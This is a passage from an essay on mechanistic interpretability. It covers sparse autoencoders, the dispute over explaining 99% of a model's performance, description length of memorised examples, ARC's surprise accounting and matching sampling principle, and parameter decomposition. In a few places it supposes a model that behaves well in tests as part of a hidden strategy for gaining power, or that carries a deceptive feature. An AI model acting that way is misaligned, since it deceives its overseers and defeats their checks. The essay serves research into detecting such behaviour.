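Larger dictionaries have not settled the matter. Some of their extra features are new, such as a group for earthquakes that Templeton and colleagues found in the two larger dictionaries but not in the smallest. Others are finer versions of old ones, as when a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this splitting often continues as dictionaries grow. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that training the same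 autoencoder twice on the same model and data can produce different concepts.

Rare concepts remain a problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features from image models with human labels for the images. One rare label was for birds with purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for the matching feature showed such a bird. The paper also finds that larger dictionaries match more labels even when the autoencoder is untrained, because a larger set of random features contains more accidental matches. It therefore subtracts the untrained autoencoder's score.

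Calculating the percentage of features found would also require the model's total number of features, which nobody knows. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that researchers choose the size of the dictionary, which is separate from the number of features in the model.

Bushnaq doubts that the features in a dictionary are always the ones the model uses. In a comment on Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues' *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Bushnaq imagines a network that draws animals using fifty quantities, such as furriness and tail length. An autoencoder might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", although the part of the network that draws them uses only the fifty quantities. The dictionary would cover the animals in the data without explaining how the network draws any of them.

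Sam Marks replied with an experiment on a small language model. An autoencoder trained on a copy of the model with random weights found mostly meaningless features and some for single tokens. The features from the trained model looked much better. So the data alone cannot account for most of the features that autoencoders find, but the experiment doesn't show that the model computes with them.

### The dispute over 99%

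In the dialogue, Ryan Greenblatt argues that explaining a large language model requires recovering about 99% of its performance. Using one-token or two-token statistics as a baseline, Greenblatt roughly estimates that an explanation scoring below 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, but adds that the numbers need checking. An explanation scoring 90% might then cover only abilities that much weaker models also have, and these may not include anything dangerous.

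Neel Nanda finds the comparison compelling but doesn't accept the threshold. Nanda thinks most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, not from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. One might explain those places without explaining 99% of everything. Nanda also suspects that the test itself causes some of the missing performance, because replacing one part of a network gives the other parts inputs that didn't occur in training. Greenblatt's side replies that a wrong explanation is the simpler reason for a drop in performance.

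If Nanda is right that the important differences are concentrated in a few places, an average score can't show whether an explanation includes them. An explanation that scores 80% might include them all when one that scores 99% includes none. The test suggested in the dialogue is better: choose a task that small models can't do and see whether an explanation preserves most of the larger model's advantage. Even Nanda thinks that anyone hoping to rule out a deceptive feature by listing all of a model's features would have to meet a stricter standard, something like 99.9%.

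Explanations at the time fell well short of either figure. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* estimates that replacing induction heads with code that only does induction would recover perhaps 10% to 20% of their contribution. Researchers could explain 77% of the effect of a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating earlier words, but only 30% to 40% with a more specific account. In the comments, Rohin Shah says that circuits small enough to be useful don't reach 99% even for a single behaviour.

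Nanda's team has since given up ambitious reverse-engineering. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a shift to tasks on current models where the team can test whether a method helps with a safety problem. A method can pass such a test without explaining any particular share of the network. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, by contrast, argues that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, that risks often arise in those cases, and that an interpretation which misses them is therefore much less useful for safety.

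Any threshold also affects the explanation. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit's size as the smallest number of components that carry a task's answer with a success rate above some threshold. With the threshold at 95%, one language model's circuit went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training. The paper also shows that the number of experiments needed to confirm a claim about a circuit's size grows with the inverse square of the distance between the success rate and the threshold. If the best circuit beats the threshold by one percentage point instead of two, confirming it takes about four times as many experiments.

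Bushnaq's objection applies to any fixed threshold. The same error in a model's outputs probably corresponds to far more lost structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, because a stronger model has many circuits that each improve its predictions only slightly. The earlier rule for compute gives a rough estimate of this effect. Raising a weak model's loss from 4.0 to 4.2 nats is like training it with a third of the compute, while raising a strong model's loss from 2.0 to 2.2 is like training it with an eighth. Compute is only a proxy for structure, which nobody can count directly. But if the two rise together, an explanation held to the same error will leave out more of each stronger model.

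## Does describing memorised examples make an explanation shorter?

Coverage scores don't account for an explanation's length. A table of every output a network gives would score 100% and explain very little. Description length corrects for this by adding the bits needed to write down an explanation to the bits needed to record whatever it leaves unexplained. A longer explanation lowers this total only if it removes more bits from the unexplained part than it adds to the explanation. When memorised examples have nothing in common, describing them adds almost exactly as many bits as it removes.

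### A rule with 500 exceptions

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present this sum as a message. Alice and Bob both have the same images, and Alice has to send Bob the labels. She sends a model first, and then the corrections that Bob needs to get from the model's predictions to the actual labels. If she chooses the model that makes the whole message shortest, its length is

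$$L(y \mid x) = \min_\theta \{\, L(\theta) - \log_2 Q_\theta(y \mid x) \,\}$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model $\theta$, and $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the actual labels $y$ of the images $x$. A label with a probability of ½ takes 1 bit, and a label with a probability of 0.95 takes 0.07 bits. Statisticians call this a two-part code, and preferring the model with the smallest total number of bits is called the minimum description length principle. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, used it to build decision trees, which classify examples by a series of questions.

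Suppose there are 10,000 images with labels of 0 or 1. A simple rule gives the right label for 9,500 of them, and the other 500, chosen at random, have the opposite label. A network has memorised all 500, so its outputs match the labels exactly, and we want to explain those outputs. Suppose also that the rule takes 100 bits to state. (It could take far fewer. Picking one of nine agreed models takes only $\log_2 9$, or 3.2 bits, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out.)

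We could state the rule and list the exceptions. There are about $2^{2858}$ ways to choose 500 images from 10,000, so identifying the right set takes 2,858 bits, plus 13 to state that there are 500. The total is less than 6 bits per exception. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (Boullé, Clérot and Hue, 2016) compares several codes for data of this kind and suggests using an enumerative code like this one in practice.

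We could instead say that the network follows the rule with a 5% error rate. Each of the 9,500 ordinary labels then takes 0.074 bits to encode, and each exception takes 4.32. The total is 2,864 bits, plus about 7 to state the error rate.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rule with a 5% error rate | 107 | 2,864 | 2,971 |
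| Rule with a list of exceptions | 2,971 | 0 | 2,971 |

Listing the memorised examples raises the explanation's coverage from 95% of the outputs to 100%, but it doesn't shorten the total description. The bits needed to specify the remaining 5% of outputs are now counted as part of the explanation instead of separately.

The explanations no longer tie if they must also predict what the network does with new images. Suppose the network follows the rule on all of 10,000 new images. An explanation that predicts a 5% error rate then wastes 740 bits, and the rule with its list wastes none. But a third explanation, that the network follows the rule except on about 5% of its training images, does just as well as the list. Stating it takes only a few more bits than stating the error rate alone, as long as we know which images were in the training set. It describes the memorised examples as a class,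 much as Vaintrob proposes, without listing them.

### When a list pays for itself

A list can save bits if the exceptions share a pattern. Suppose all 500 come from one careless annotator, who labelled 1,000 of the images and got half of them wrong. Once we know which images the annotator labelled, it takes about 1,000 bits to specify which labels are wrong, a saving of more than 1,800 bits. If the annotator labelled only those 500 images and got every one wrong, describing the exceptions takes almost no bits, but then they follow a second rule.

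Listing a memorised passage can also save bits if the passage is repeated. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a two-part code can store a repeated pattern once in the model instead of encoding it each time it occurs. For example, if a 32-token passage takes 92 bits to encode without memorisation, 30 separate copies take about 2,800 bits. Writing the passage once and recording where each copy begins in a training set of 6 trillion tokens takes about 1,300. With only one copy, listing the passage adds about 42 bits, because the text has to be encoded either way and its position must also be recorded. Listing starts to save bits at about two copies, so including the fan quotation does shorten a description of the training text.

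The third case is a shared storage format, which matters if we want to describe the network's weights as well as its outputs. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the 500 exceptions would fill about 800 parameters, which take about 12,700 bits to write out at 16 bits each. A reader might be able to work out the same parameters from a description of the format and the list of exceptions, and the list takes less than 2,900 bits. That is the best case, because part of every weight comes from accidents of training that neither the list nor the format would predict. The format is still the valuable part of such an explanation, because we describe it once and use it for every exception.

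### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) applies a similar sum to explanations of a particular circuit or network. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof. It can assume that the system has no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out, and make a best guess on that basis. Its quality depends on

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

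The surprise of the explanation measures, in bits, how much it relies on coincidence. A feature that could just as easily have been otherwise adds 1 bit. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still seems once we know those features.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It has eight inputs, and its top and bottom halves feed into one last gate. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

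| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs, so knowing that the last gate is an OR makes each of the 256 results less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe, one for each pair of matching positions, and reduces the total surprise of the results by barely more than that. The pattern of ANDs and ORs takes another 7 bits, and together the two patterns show that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. For any input, one half outputs TRUE, so the final OR does too.

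The third row of the table gives a reason not to drop memorised examples too quickly. The pattern of NOT gates was almost useless by itself, but the complete explanation depends on it. Similarly, a list of memorised examples that does not shorten the explanation now could become useful if somebody later found a pattern in it.

Surprise accounting has a different purpose from minimum description length. Given only the circuit's 256 outputs, the best model by minimum description length would be "always TRUE", which is very short but doesn't describe the gates. Surprise accounting starts from the actual circuit, and the explanation has to show why this arrangement of gates always outputs TRUE.

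The number of bits a coincidence counts for depends on the reference class, meaning the set of circuits or networks with which we compare ours. ARC got its figure of 23 bits by assuming that AND and OR are equally likely. If 90% of gates in comparable circuits were ORs, an OR at the end would count for only 0.15 bits, but a matching AND and OR would be rarer and count for about 2.5 bits per pair. The same explanation would then total about 32 bits. There is no agreed reference class for neural networks, so counting the bits remains partly informal.

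The choice of comparison networks matters a great deal for memorised examples. A network with random weights would be extremely unlikely to give all 500 exceptional labels, whereas networks trained on the same images would all give them because they would have memorised those labels.

When a network memorises facts, ARC considers a lookup table good enough if there is no explanation based on how the network generalises. Such an explanation, if it exists, may have less total surprise. For the 500 exceptions, either the table or the error rate is good enough.

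In the AlgZoo post, ARC also defines a model as fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. One of the tiny networks has 10 parameters and finds the smaller of two numbers, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing pairs of coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that are equal to within one part in 2,048. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. It has not managed anything similar for a model with 432 parameters.

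This definition seems to imply that one could fully understand a network without identifying any of its memorised examples. Training needed roughly 2,860 bits of optimisation to fit 500 random exceptions. An explanation that leaves 2,860 bits of surprise about these exceptions would therefore stay within the limit, and so would one that lists them all. If this inference is right, full understanding in ARC's sense guarantees less than the name suggests.

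### Separating structure from random detail

Two explanations with the same total length can differ in how much of that length describes structure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a random string has a complexity about equal to its length. The 10,000 labels have a complexity of roughly 2,970 bits, nearly all of which comes from the exceptions.

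Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, explain a related measure, called sophistication, that counts only the structure. It splits the description of a string $x$ into a set $S$ of similar strings and the extra bits that pick out $x$ from that set:

$$\text{soph}_c(x) = \min_{S \ni x}\{\,K(S) \;:\; K(S) + \log_2 |S| \le K(x) + c\,\}$$

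Here $|S|$ is the number of strings in the set, and $c$ is a small allowance. The formula selects the simplest set that gives a description whose total length is within $c$ of the shortest possible.

For our labels, the set could contain only the actual sequence, which would take about 2,970 bits to describe, or it could contain every sequence that breaks the rule exactly 500 times. The larger set takes about 113 bits to describe (100 for the rule and 13 for the number 500), and picking out the right sequence takes the other 2,858. The totals are the same, so sophistication uses the set with the shorter description. It counts the rule and the number of exceptions as structure, and which examples are exceptions as random detail. This is the best formal argument for describing unrelated memorised examples as a class.

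Aaronson and colleagues compare sophistication with a simpler approach, in which a researcher smooths away details that seem incidental and measures the complexity of what remains. The choice of smoothing may reflect the researcher's prejudices. Vaintrob's proposal to pick a degree of generality and ignore everything below it has the same weakness. Sophistication would remove the need for this choice, but no program can compute it in general. It is also brittle, since a slight increase in $c$ can reduce it from nearly the full length of a string to almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues add that nobody can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain limit, which is usually no more than a few thousand bits, while large AI models contain terabytes.

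They propose a version for observers with limited computing power. Among the programs that run within a time limit $T$, they choose

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\}$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program and the second term is the average number of bits it leaves over when it predicts the data $X$. They call the length of the winning program epiplexity, and break ties in favour of the shorter program. The time limit makes a practical difference. If a good pseudorandom number generator had picked the 500 exceptions from a 128-bit seed, a short program could reproduce them all, so their Kolmogorov complexity would be low. But no one could find the pattern with a realistic amount of computation, and Finzi and colleagues' measure would treat the exceptions as random.

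Estimating such quantities for a neural network requires deciding how precisely to record its weights, and Yang and colleagues note that this choice affects the result. Both papers avoid the choice by using a prequential code, in which Alice and Bob train identical networks as the labels arrive. Sending each label takes a number of bits equal to its surprisal under the networks just before they train on it. Bob ends up with the trained network without Alice sending any weights.

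The two papers then subtract different quantities to separate the model from the noise, and this determines whether memorised examples count as part of the model. Yang and colleagues subtract the code length of the training labels under the finished network. If the network has memorised the 500 exceptions, their code length is close to zero, so all the surprise they caused during training counts as part of the model. Finzi and colleagues measure the area between the loss curve and the final loss, in training where the data come from the same distribution as the test data. Memorising the 500 exceptions doesn't lower the loss on fresh data, so by this estimate they should count as noise. This is again the choice between training loss and test loss, in different units. On two image datasets, Yang and colleagues' measure has correlations above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance,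 as expected of a measure that includes memorisation.

*Local Compositional Complexity* (Mahon, 2025) settles the matter by convention. It divides the shortest description of some data into a structured and an unstructured portion, and scores only the structured one. In one example, the structured portion groups data points into clusters. A point that fits no cluster well goes into the unstructured portion if writing it out in full is shorter, because it contributes to no consistent pattern. Random noise has a longer total description than speech or photographs, but its score is near zero.

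ARC hopes that programs for estimating a network's behaviour can always at least match sampling. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher says the current best guess is to convey the network's structure to these programs using compression inspired by sophistication. The researcher calls these ideas half-baked and says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

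### Splitting the weights into parts

A description of a network's outputs can treat memorised examples as noise. This is harder for a description of the weights, because it has to account for the weights that store those examples.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method that writes a network's weights as a sum of parts. An optimiser adjusts the parts so that they add up to the original weights, only a few are needed for any one input, and each is as simple as possible. For each input, the method estimates how much each part contributes to the output, keeps the parts that contribute most, and trains those to reproduce the output by themselves. The researcher decides beforehand how many parts to keep per batch of inputs.

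Braun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a stored fact, that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across several layers, but together they could form one part. Removing that part should affect only the inputs for which the network uses the fact. If this works, a memorised example could have its own part. So far the method has recovered known mechanisms only in toy networks, often after extensive tuning. Braun and colleagues leave memorisation to future work, as does a successor paper, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025).

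Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a language model with 67 million parameters. They call the new method adversarial parameter decomposition. It rewrites each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each part $U_c V_c^{\top}$ responds to one pattern of activity and writes one other pattern. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the parts fail to reproduce, and including it guarantees that the sum is exact. (The exactness covers only the 24 matrices they decomposed. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to and from internal activity, which hold more than half of the model's parameters.)

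A separate network assigns each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for every token. Removing any combination of parts with an importance of 0, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the output should never depend on it.

This strict test prevents an explanation from simply storing the right output for each training input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a fake decomposition with one part for every training input. Each part gives the right output for its own input and is switched off for all others. This decomposition would reproduce the model perfectly on the training data but explain nothing about how the model works. It fails once an adversary can switch on several parts at a time, because the parts interfere with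 one another.

A penalty on the total importance keeps the number of active parts small. Its weight in the training objective effectively sets how detailed the explanation is. If the weight is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model poorly, and if it is too low, too many parts are active at once. Bushnaq and colleagues found this weight to be one of the most sensitive settings. They suggest that a later version could offer an adjustable cut-off, ranging from short, rough descriptions to long, accurate ones, which would trace what information theorists call a rate-distortion curve.

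The finished decomposition has about 10,000 parts in use, and the model needs about 205 of them for an average token. The table shows how well the model predicts new text when only some of the parts are running.

| What is running | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the others randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
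| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The adversary does much more damage than random weakening. The average divergence between the model's predictions and the decomposition's was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, and 40 nats after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not perfect robustness, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise in circuits that the model isn't really using.

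They are also unsure that their method shortens the right description. It searches for a short list of the weights that the model uses on each input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, including how the parts interact, but they have no general measure of how simple a part's computation is. They call the current objective a proxy.

Giving a memorised passage its own part keeps the description of every other input short, because the part is inactive there, but it makes the full inventory of parts longer. A part of one of the model's larger matrices consists of 3,840 numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a rarely used part can be recorded less precisely, but even at one bit per number, it would take about 40 times as many bits as a 32-token passage that takes 92 bits to record. For someone who only wants to know what the model memorised, it would be better to write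 down the passage.

### Where a memorised example would end up

Neither the sum nor the penalty determines which part would contain a memorised example, so what follows is an inference from how adversarial parameter decomposition works.

The training objective should favour a separate part for a memorised passage, if the passage appears while the method is running. At the paper's settings, marking one part as important for one token adds roughly 0.0003 nats to the loss, while failing to reproduce a memorised token could add several. An extra penalty on parts that are often active also favours specialised ones.

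However, most memorised passages may never come up in the decomposition's training data. The language model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and the decomposition on about 13 billion from the same collection, so a passage that occurred only once in the model's training data would probably be missing from the decomposition's. Nothing in the method would then keep that passage's weights together. A strong penalty keeps the remainder small, so most of those weights would probably be scattered among parts that do other things, and the rest would stay in the remainder.

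Two rare passages could also share a part even if both appeared in the data. The penalty on frequent activity depends only on how often a part is active within one batch of about 33,000 tokens. If the passages never appear in the same batch, giving them separate parts doesn't lower the penalty. If the model computes a memorised answer partly with general mechanisms, as in Du and colleagues' experiments with corrupted sums, some of the relevant weights would belong to general parts anyway.

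A researcher could miss a memorised passage even if the method gave it a separate part that captured it perfectly. Bushnaq and colleagues count a part as alive if its average importance is above one in a million. A part that was fully important for only one 32-token passage in 13 billion tokens would have an average importance of about two in a billion, so it would count as dead.

A memorised example could most easily go unnoticed in the remainder. Removing the remainder raises the loss on new text by only 0.01 nats. But that is twice the 0.005 nats by which memorisation lowered the loss in the earlier example of one memorised token in a thousand, so a remainder of this size could hold all of that memorisation. The method also penalises the remainder's size but not its complexity, whereas a two-part code would count every bit of the remainder towards the total length.

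Some results suggest that memorisation could be isolated in this way. In a small regression problem, Bernstein and colleagues identified the model components responsible for memorising particular tasks, and suppressing that memorisation improved performance on new tasks. A similar test of the language model would start with passages it can recite. One could remove the remainder and see which passages the model still recites, then remove the parts one at a time to see which ones each recitation depends on.

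## Can brute facts be told apart from behaviour that needs explaining?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would accept an explanation that is as long as the network itself, provided that it accounts for all the structure the network has learned. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes such an explanation as a formal object that may be as incomprehensible to people as the network is. Nobody has to read it, because a program takes it as input and uses it to estimate how the network behaves.

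This may answer Vaintrob's complaint about the labour of explaining every stored digit, since a program would do the work, but it doesn't settle what there is to explain about each one.

### "Obama" after "Barack"

The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025) recommends three critical posts by David Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025 because its plans no longer seemed viable to him. His greatest worry about ARC's explanations concerns very simple facts.

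GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the second name usually followed the first in the training data, and there is nothing more to find in the network. One could trace the causes further back, through the 2008 election and the state of the economy to the Big Bang, but none of that is inside GPT-2. Matolcsi calls a fact like the pairing of these names an empirical regularity. The 7 labelled 1 is another, because studying the network will not reveal why somebody chose the wrong label.

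If some facts are exempt from explanation, someone has to decide which ones. Suppose a model behaves well in tests whenever the prompt asks it to. A researcher could treat this as another pattern from the training data that needs no explanation. But the good behaviour might be part of a strategy for gaining power, and exempting it would then defeat the purpose of ARC's research.

Brute facts and behaviour that needs explaining differ in whether the network does any further reasoning to produce the behaviour. Nobody knows this before examining the network, so the distinction doesn't help decide what to examine.

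### Apples, the Moon and gravity

In early 2025, ARC planned to let a scoring rule guide an algorithm, rather than draw a fixed line between brute facts and behaviour that needs explaining. The algorithm's compute would be limited to a percentage of that used in training. Ideally, it would treat "Obama" after "Barack" as an axiom, but would easily break "behaves well in tests" down into a wish for power and a belief about tests, if that was how the model worked.

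Matolcsi uses the term "capacity allocation" for the problem of dividing up this budget. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and use both facts, without having a theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation of its behaviour would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. But a scoring rule that rewarded this could lead the algorithm to try to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model doesn't contain. The search could need far more compute than training did, and use up the budget before it reached anything related to deception.

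Matolcsi doubts that it makes sense to reward the algorithm only for explanations that the model itself "knows". ARC was then studying a tiny network that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, and it means little to ask what that network knows. Explaining only the model's reasoning, and not its knowledge of the world, wouldn't help much either. The two are probably hard to separate, and the model's reasoning may have causes that the model knows nothing about, just as people can be unaware of the causes of their own psychology.

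A commenter on Matolcsi's post replied that training already solves this problem. A network doesn't have enough parameters to store "apples fall", "pears fall" and every similar fact separately, so it compresses them into something more general, but it stores "Obama" as a bare fact. Minimising the loss separates the two kinds of fact without anyone having to specify which are basic, and minimising a well-chosen score for explanations might do the same.

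The analogy with training is weaker than it looks, because training only has to find whatever improves the model's predictions. ARC's algorithm would have to find a hidden motive even if it made no difference to the model's performance, without wasting effort on the many other things that make no difference.

### ARC's revised plan

A long reply to Matolcsi's post appeared in 2026. Its writer, who mentions having just returned to ARC, is almost certainly Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director.

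Christiano no longer wants to exempt anything from explanation in a purely computational system, where both the network and the source of its inputs are fully specified. ARC had once expected to treat some logical facts as brute, such as the chess player's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. This was worrying because anyone who accepts the value of a queen without an explanation might also accept "the model tells the truth" without one. Now, if losing its queen makes a chess-playing network 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC wants to deduce that figure from the network and the rules, more accurately than it could estimate it by playing a number of games.

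The only remaining brute facts concern data from an unknown source. They include facts about a model's surroundings, such as the fact that a calculator gives the right answer when the model uses it. ARC would learn these facts by training a predictor, then take them as given and derive the network's behaviour from them.

The revision in effect exempts the data from explanation instead of the network. ARC would simply record that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in English text, but it would have to derive that GPT-2 outputs "Obama" after "Barack", because that is a fact about a fixed set of weights. Likewise, the network's ability to reproduce the wrong label on the 7 needs an explanation, though the label itself does not. The same distinction applies to good behaviour. The training data may contain many polite answers to polite requests, but why this particular model answers politely is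 a question about its weights.

ARC must still choose which facts about the data to take as given. Christiano proposes preferring simpler facts instead of drawing a fixed line. A handful of parameters can represent the link between "Barack" and "Obama". But the claim that model M always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as M itself, since stating it precisely means describing M. For OLMo 3 32B, that could take about 500 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. Somebody could conceivably have filtered the data to remove every case in which M misbehaves, but no reasonable learner would adopt such a complicated hypothesis. Sometimes the data have no simpler description. If they pair each input with a random label or the output of a random function, one can only record the pairs.

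It is less clear how this preference would handle the apples and the Moon. Given enough such facts, a theory of gravity is simpler than a list of them, so preferring simplicity could again lead to a theory that the model lacks. Christiano wants to record roughly the same facts as the model has learned, and expects that learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss would capture at least those. That expectation would still be met if the explanation also included Newton's theory.

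Christiano admits that this is still a capacity allocation problem, although it now concerns only the data. ARC has given this problem less attention than the rest of the plan, and combining the two parts raises conceptual problems that ARC has not solved. Christiano also concedes that explaining everything inside the network makes the programme look much more ambitious. But failure should be easier to recognise, because if ARC can't explain a fully specified system, it can no longer call the behaviour an empirical regularity.

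Replacing the data with a generator does not make everything computational. ARC points out in *Competing with sampling* that a generative model can turn random noise into pictures of animals, which then serve as inputs to a classifier. But the generator must have been trained on real pictures, so it has empirical regularities of its own. In the 2025 discussion, one of ARC's researchers agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the problem.

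### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges an explanation of a network by whether it lets a program estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does. Sampling means running the network on $N$ random inputs and taking the mean, which has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by $N$. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a program with the right explanation can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation.

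Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and split its input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, both strings of random bits. The program $G$ has to estimate the average output over $x$ for a given $c$. It receives the weights, the explanation $\pi$, the context, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that corresponds to sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs. For every network of a given design there should be an explanation that meets these conditions for every $\varepsilon$:

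- The explanation is no larger than the network, up to a constant factor: $|\pi| \le O(|\theta|)$.
- The program takes no longer than sampling, again up to a constant factor: $O\!\left(\text{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2\right)$.
- Its error is no larger than that of sampling, on average over contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

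- The program is mechanistic, which means roughly that it works by deduction.

The context is there to stop an explanation from simply stating the answer, as it could if there were only one average to estimate. With a context of 100 bits there are $2^{100}$ averages, far too many to write down in an explanation the size of the network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton explains the idea by contrasting it with sampling. If the output is large on one input, sampling relies on the cause also being present in other inputs, without identifying it, whereas a mechanistic program has to identify the cause. Suppose there are grounds to expect an average output of 0, and the program then tries 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. The mechanistic estimate is $100/2^n$, because there is no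 reason yet to expect a 1 on any untried input.

An explanation gives reasons why the true probability of an output differs from an estimate that assumes independence. For example, a circuit might output 1 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1. On uniformly random inputs, the inputs in each pair have a 1/4 chance of both being 1, so treating the pairs as independent gives 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, and the explanation for the difference is that both pairs contain $x_2$.

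The conjecture is only that a good explanation exists. A stronger version is that a second program can find the explanation while the network trains, in about the time training takes. Christiano gives this less than an even chance of being tractable. ARC wants to watch training partly because the structure may be impossible to recover afterwards. ARC's Michael Winer notes that most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

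### Ten bits and 1,024 outputs

*Competing with sampling* uses a circuit that reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1 to illustrate the division between what an explanation covers and what it leaves out. A rough analysis suggests that the circuit should output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. If the outputs were independent coin flips, a gap of one percentage point over $2^{100}$ inputs would be about 22 trillion standard deviations, so there must be a reason for it.

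The circuit outputs 1 on about 49% of inputs because its output depends only on the first 10 bits, and it happens to output 1 for about 502 of their 1,024 possible patterns. In 1,024 coin flips, the share of heads typically misses 50% by about 1.6 points, so 49% is unremarkable and needs no further explanation.

The explanation is therefore that only those 10 bits matter. It leaves out the 49% and the 1,024 outputs, which ARC regards as unexplainable randomness. The program finds the 49% by running the circuit once for each pattern. If it doesn't have time for all of them, it runs as many as it can and counts each remaining pattern as half a 1. The table compares its typical error with that of sampling, averaged over circuits of this kind.

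| Runs of the circuit | Program with the explanation (percentage points) | Sampling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 512 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 |

With few runs, the explanation helps only a little, which is why ARC's general conjecture is about matching sampling rather than beating it. ARC expects a much larger advantage in trained networks because they have much more structure.

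### Where memorised content would go

Memorised labels resemble the 1,024 outputs. The program receives the weights as well as the explanation, so the explanation doesn't have to repeat what the weights store. The explanation could identify the part of the network that stores the labels of individual images and describe how the network retrieves them. The program could then run the network on as many of those images as it had time for. This approach is close to describing memorised examples as a class, except that a program must be able to use the description to make accurate estimates.

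The circuit's 49% is an accident, but a network that reproduces 500 random labels does so because training selected weights with that effect. ARC holds that an explanation should leave out accidents but include anything unusual about the weights that comes from how training selected them. An explanation of the network's training loss would therefore have to include the fact that training fitted those 500 labels, though it could refer to the data and the weights instead of listing the labels.

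An explanation the size of the network would have room to list all the text the network has memorised. Even by the higher estimate of its capacity, OLMo 3 32B can store only about 115 billion bits, whereas its weights take up about 512 billion. The list would therefore fit even if the network held nothing but memorised text. The principle allows such a list but doesn't require it.

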